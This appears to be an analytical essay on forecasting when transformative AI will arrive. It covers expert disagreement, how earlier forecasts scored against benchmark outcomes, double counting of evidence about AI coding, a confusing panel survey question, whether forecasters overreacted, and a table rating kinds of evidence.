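Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers dated the automation of every occupation decades later than that of every task. Slow adoption shouldn't account for the gap, because Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, say the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability.

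Nothing in 2026 has refuted the argument from slow adoption, but that argument is mainly about economic effects. AI companies adopt their own tools almost immediately, so clinical trials and cautious employers do little to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher. Slow adoption could still delay it indirectly if weak sales left AI companies with less money for chips.

### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord focuses more on how uncertain everyone should be than on the most likely date. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years. A forecaster who assumes that equally capable colleagues are wrong will be mistaken about half the time. Ord therefore recommends a distribution that covers every date serious experts find credible.

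Most experts' own forecasts already span a wide range of dates. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, the 10% and 90% dates were at least 50 years apart in every one. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 gave a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term and 37% for later. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038, with the middle 80% running from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science and technology, so his date depends on both the capability and some of its effects.

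He also doubts that progress on any known test shows how much is left before AGI. AI keeps mastering benchmarks that once looked like the last hurdle. There may be one more layer of ability to master or ten, and even high scores on every current test wouldn't show which. If each layer took two years from 2026, AGI would arrive in 2028 with one layer left and in 2046 with ten.

Disagreement among experts is a weaker argument if some of them have been much more accurate. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take 6 to 18 months.

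That record should change how much weight each expert gets, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and another gives 10%, weighting them equally produces an estimate of 30%, and giving the first twice as much weight raises it to 37%. The record also covers only eighteen months, and predicting benchmark scores and revenue well doesn't prove that a forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive.

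Ord published his median in March 2026 and repeated it in July, before METR reported on Anthropic. He already thought transformative AI within nine months was possible, though unlikely. The November findings are a good reason to move some probability into 2027 and 2028. They are a much weaker reason to rule out the 2040s, because they don't show how many abilities AI still lacks.

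## How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Most of the evidence that shortened timelines in 2026 traces back to AI getting better at coding, often at one company, Anthropic. Forecasters who count each sign of this improvement as separate evidence will become too confident. No one's track record settles when AGI will arrive, because a good record over a year or two shows only that someone was right to expect fast progress.

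### How earlier forecasts scored

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

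Forecasts made since then were mostly too low as well. In his October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts, Todd reports that most people expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and that models did so in April. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected the best FrontierMath score to be only 32% by the end of 2026, and it was already 40% a year earlier. The biggest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, where the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, 28 years too late.

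People who follow AI closely were better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
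|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
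| Americans who call advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, which explains some of that miss. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only about $19 billion.

The same people expected public concern about technology to be three times higher than it was. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought AI's effect on jobs would alarm people within the year. By contrast, Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

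Company leaders have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed: Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its list isn't a fair sample of forecasts. The annual State of AI Report has a broader record, though its publishers grade their own predictions. Of the 69 year-ahead predictions they made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not.

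Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Progress seems to beat expectations for AI's abilities in particular.

A good record of forecasting AI's capabilities doesn't clearly carry over to forecasting its effects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at a scenario for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and agents. But he also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened as he described. Since transformative AI is defined by its effects, its date depends partly on politics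 and the economy, which even good forecasters of AI have predicted badly.

### What a good record shows

Accuracy on forecasts of a year or two has so far been almost useless for judging whose long-run forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

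Epoch AI points out that people with long timelines may expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as people with short timelines do, but see the scores as weaker evidence of how close AGI is. This is the main difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. If both expect the same score next year, that score can't show which of them is right about AGI.

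The record is evidence against long timelines that depended on progress stalling soon. It also supports making near-term forecasts by extending current trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that did only that. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either. That result covers climate, weapons and other slow-moving subjects as well as AI, and the questions ran for only about three years. It is a reason to expect METR's trend to last through 2027, but not to assume that any trend will hold until the 2030s.

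AI may be an unusually hard subject to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Yet in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. Some forecasting experts don't think there is any anomaly to explain.

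People could disagree about how much the 2022 results count against the superforecasters, who gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasts would have been a disastrous failure. But better language models could produce all four at once, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake about language models and repeated it in four answers.

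### Counting a shared cause once

Evidence for short timelines can involve the same kind of double counting. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some date puts the odds at 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive by then than if it won't:

new odds = old odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

If three independent signals each double the odds, odds of 1:4 rise to 8:4, a probability of 67%. If all three signals reflect a single cause, the odds should double only once, to 2:4, or 33%. The formula still holds, but each ratio has to account for what the forecaster already knows, so *L*₂ and *L*₃ are both 1.

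Real signals usually overlap only partly. If the second signal adds a factor of only 1.3 and the third 1.1, the probability rises to 42%.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence, so two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still reach very different probabilities. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues for scepticism partly because changes as large and fast as those predicted for the next few years are so rare. Someone who starts at 2% and accepts all three doublings of the odds as independent reaches only 14%.

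### Many signs of better coding

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for its earlier dates, but summed them up by saying that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected. The reasons come close to sharing a single cause. Claude had become much better at coding, so METR measured longer time horizons, Kokotajlo was impressed, programmers adopted the tools and Anthropic earned more.

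Emily Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving gives four reasons that overlap in much the same way. Three of them (rapid progress in capabilities, agentic coding and revenue growth) partly reflect AI getting better at coding. The fourth, her own daily use of AI, may be more independent, since a grantmaker's work is mostly not programming.

METR's November report on Anthropic added new evidence because METR staff saw unreleased models and interviewed researchers. But its main measurement combines benchmark scores that probably reflect many of the same abilities, and Anthropic already accounted for much of the evidence in April.

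Having several measures of coding is still useful. METR might have chosen unrepresentative tasks, programmers might be following a fashion, and Anthropic's revenue might reflect higher prices. The three measures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a forecaster can be confident that AI coding has improved a great deal. That is most of what matters for forecasting the Automated Coder. But agreement among these measures can't show that an AI that is excellent at coding will soon be good at everything else.

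Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere. The mathematical results are somewhat separate evidence, since they concern another field and many came from OpenAI. But models that do well on FrontierMath also tend to do well on coding tests, perhaps because both depend on one general ability.

Trials of messy work are more independent evidence, and they mostly lower the odds of AGI arriving soon. If a forecaster starts at 20% for AGI by some date, and better coding doubles the odds while AI's failures at running a business halve them, the estimate returns to 20%. A forecaster who counts only the encouraging signals would miss the second adjustment.

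### Incentives and copying

Company leaders have an obvious reason to predict early dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suggestion that people who make the boldest claims about AI may have "at least one eye on marketing". Yet by Todd's count the leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. Their motive is a reason to expect their dates to be too early, but their record is a better guide to how far off those dates might be.

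Sceptics can have incentives too. A well-known critic of AI hype has a reputation to protect, and so does anyone who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would soon solve problems like the one it solved in September 2026. The critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Funders and their grantees also have interests.

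Forecasters copying one another is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. Lifland thinks he shortened his timeline in mid-2024 partly because of the people he was spending time with, and Kokotajlo chose one of his August 2026 inputs partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Williams says many people in AI safety and the rationalist and effective altruist communities have "coalesced" around the view that AI will soon improve itself and transform the world. He takes that view seriously, partly because some of its supporters have forecast AI's abilities well.

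It often makes sense to move towards what others think. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts helps because different people's mistakes partly cancel, but if nine people copy a tenth, the average is as wrong as the tenth person was. When the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel and others all revised their views within days of METR's report, they supplied several judgements of a single piece of evidence.

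### A panel question that went wrong

Expert panels such as LEAP reduce copying because members answer separately. But they depend heavily on clear questions, and one of LEAP's most quoted results came from a confusing one.

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would say, at that date, that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. These figures are predicted shares of a future vote, although the institute first published them as the chances of the two scenarios.

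Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 10% would if it didn't. She should expect an average share of 26% (20% of 90 plus 80% of 10), but the share she thinks most likely is 10%. Readers would want to know her 20%, and neither answer gives it. The institute's scoring rewarded the 26% answer, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

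Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, pointed out that these panellists could still pick "slow" as the best match, and that some others thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

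The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording, but team members defended asking about a future vote, because they can score such forecasts in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. That aim is sensible, but also asking panellists for their own probabilities would have avoided the confusion. The mistake affected one question out of 18, so it is no reason to dismiss the rest of the panel's work. In its 2026 question about AGI, the institute asked for a probability, which is easier to interpret than a share of votes.

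### Whether forecasters overreacted

Many forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. The evidence also changed direction, so this may not be the overreaction it looks like. A rough check is to square each revision to a forecaster's probability and add up the squares until the outcome is known. A well-calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision, so the total should on average be *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability.

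At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within four years. If he neither overreacts nor underreacts to news, the squares of his revisions should add up, on average, to about 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19, by the time the outcome is known. He moved to 15% and then to just under 30%, and the squares of those two changes add up to about 0.03. That is a sixth of the expected total, with more than a quarter of the time gone, so his reversal is not a sign of overreaction.

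The jump in November was far larger. Lifland's August forecast implies roughly a 20% chance of the Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and less for the harder Superhuman AI Researcher. By 10 November he thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Moving from 20% only to 50% adds 0.09 to the sum of his squared changes in probability, and he should have expected that sum to reach 0.16 by the time the answer was known. One report therefore accounts for more than half of the expected revision. That can be justified, but only if the report was exceptionally informative.

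Lifland and colleagues said they wanted to publish their new dates quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Tadepalli subtitled his second thoughts about METR's report "people are updating too quickly".

Forecasters can also react too slowly. Every revision in FutureSearch's tracker in early 2026 went the same way, and the tracker's author felt he already knew which way he would revise his forecast next. As he points out, a forecaster who feels that way should revise now. He also noticed that timelines shortened while ChatGPT was the main news, lengthened when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were, and shortened again with Anthropic's success. This pattern suggests that forecasters give too much weight to whichever company has released something recently.

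### Rating the signals

The table rates each kind of evidence as a guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Directness is how closely the evidence relates to that milestone, and measurability is how precisely outsiders can check it. Independence is how much the evidence adds for someone who already knows that AI has become much better at coding. A high rating for bias is bad.

The signals closest to the milestone are generally the hardest to measure, so a forecaster can't simply rely on the best-measured ones.

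| Signal | Directness | Measurability | Independence | Exposure to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test scores | Low: no score marks the arrival of transformative AI | High: Epoch AI combines public results from many models | Medium: the tests are varied but favour coding and mathematics | Medium: companies train for well-known tests |
| Open problems in mathematics | Low: few jobs consist of proving a precisely stated claim | High: a computer can check many of the proofs | Medium: another field, but perhaps the same general ability | Low: no model can memorise a proof that nobody has found |
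| Software time horizons | Medium: close to the Automated Coder, further from other work | Medium: the trend is clear, but readings above 16 hours are unreliable | Low: they measure coding itself | Low: METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Projects finished by coding agents | Medium: real work, but easy to check | Low: few cases, often judged by the people who ran them | Low: another view of coding ability | Medium: people publicise striking successes |
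| AI companies' revenue | Low: customers pay for useful tools that can't replace workers | High: companies report it, though they count some sales differently | Low: coding tools drove much of Anthropic's growth | Medium: companies want to impress investors |
| First-hand use and reported uplift | Medium: covers the whole job, including checking and fixing | Low: users misjudge how much time they save | Low: most of the surveys cover technical staff | High: enthusiasts reply more often and remember successes |
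| Faster AI research at Anthropic | High: most early dates depend on this feedback | Low: estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic redacted key evidence | Medium: new inside evidence, but from one company | Medium: METR was independent, but Anthropic controlled publication |
| Trials of messy work | High: much of the economy consists of such work | Low: few trials and no common scale | High: success depends on planning and judgement more than code | Medium: testers can choose tasks that AI is likely to fail |
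| Other people's forecasts | Medium: they name a date, but definitions differ | Low: nobody can score an AGI date yet | Low: forecasters read the same reports and one another | High: reputation, money and social pressure all play a part |
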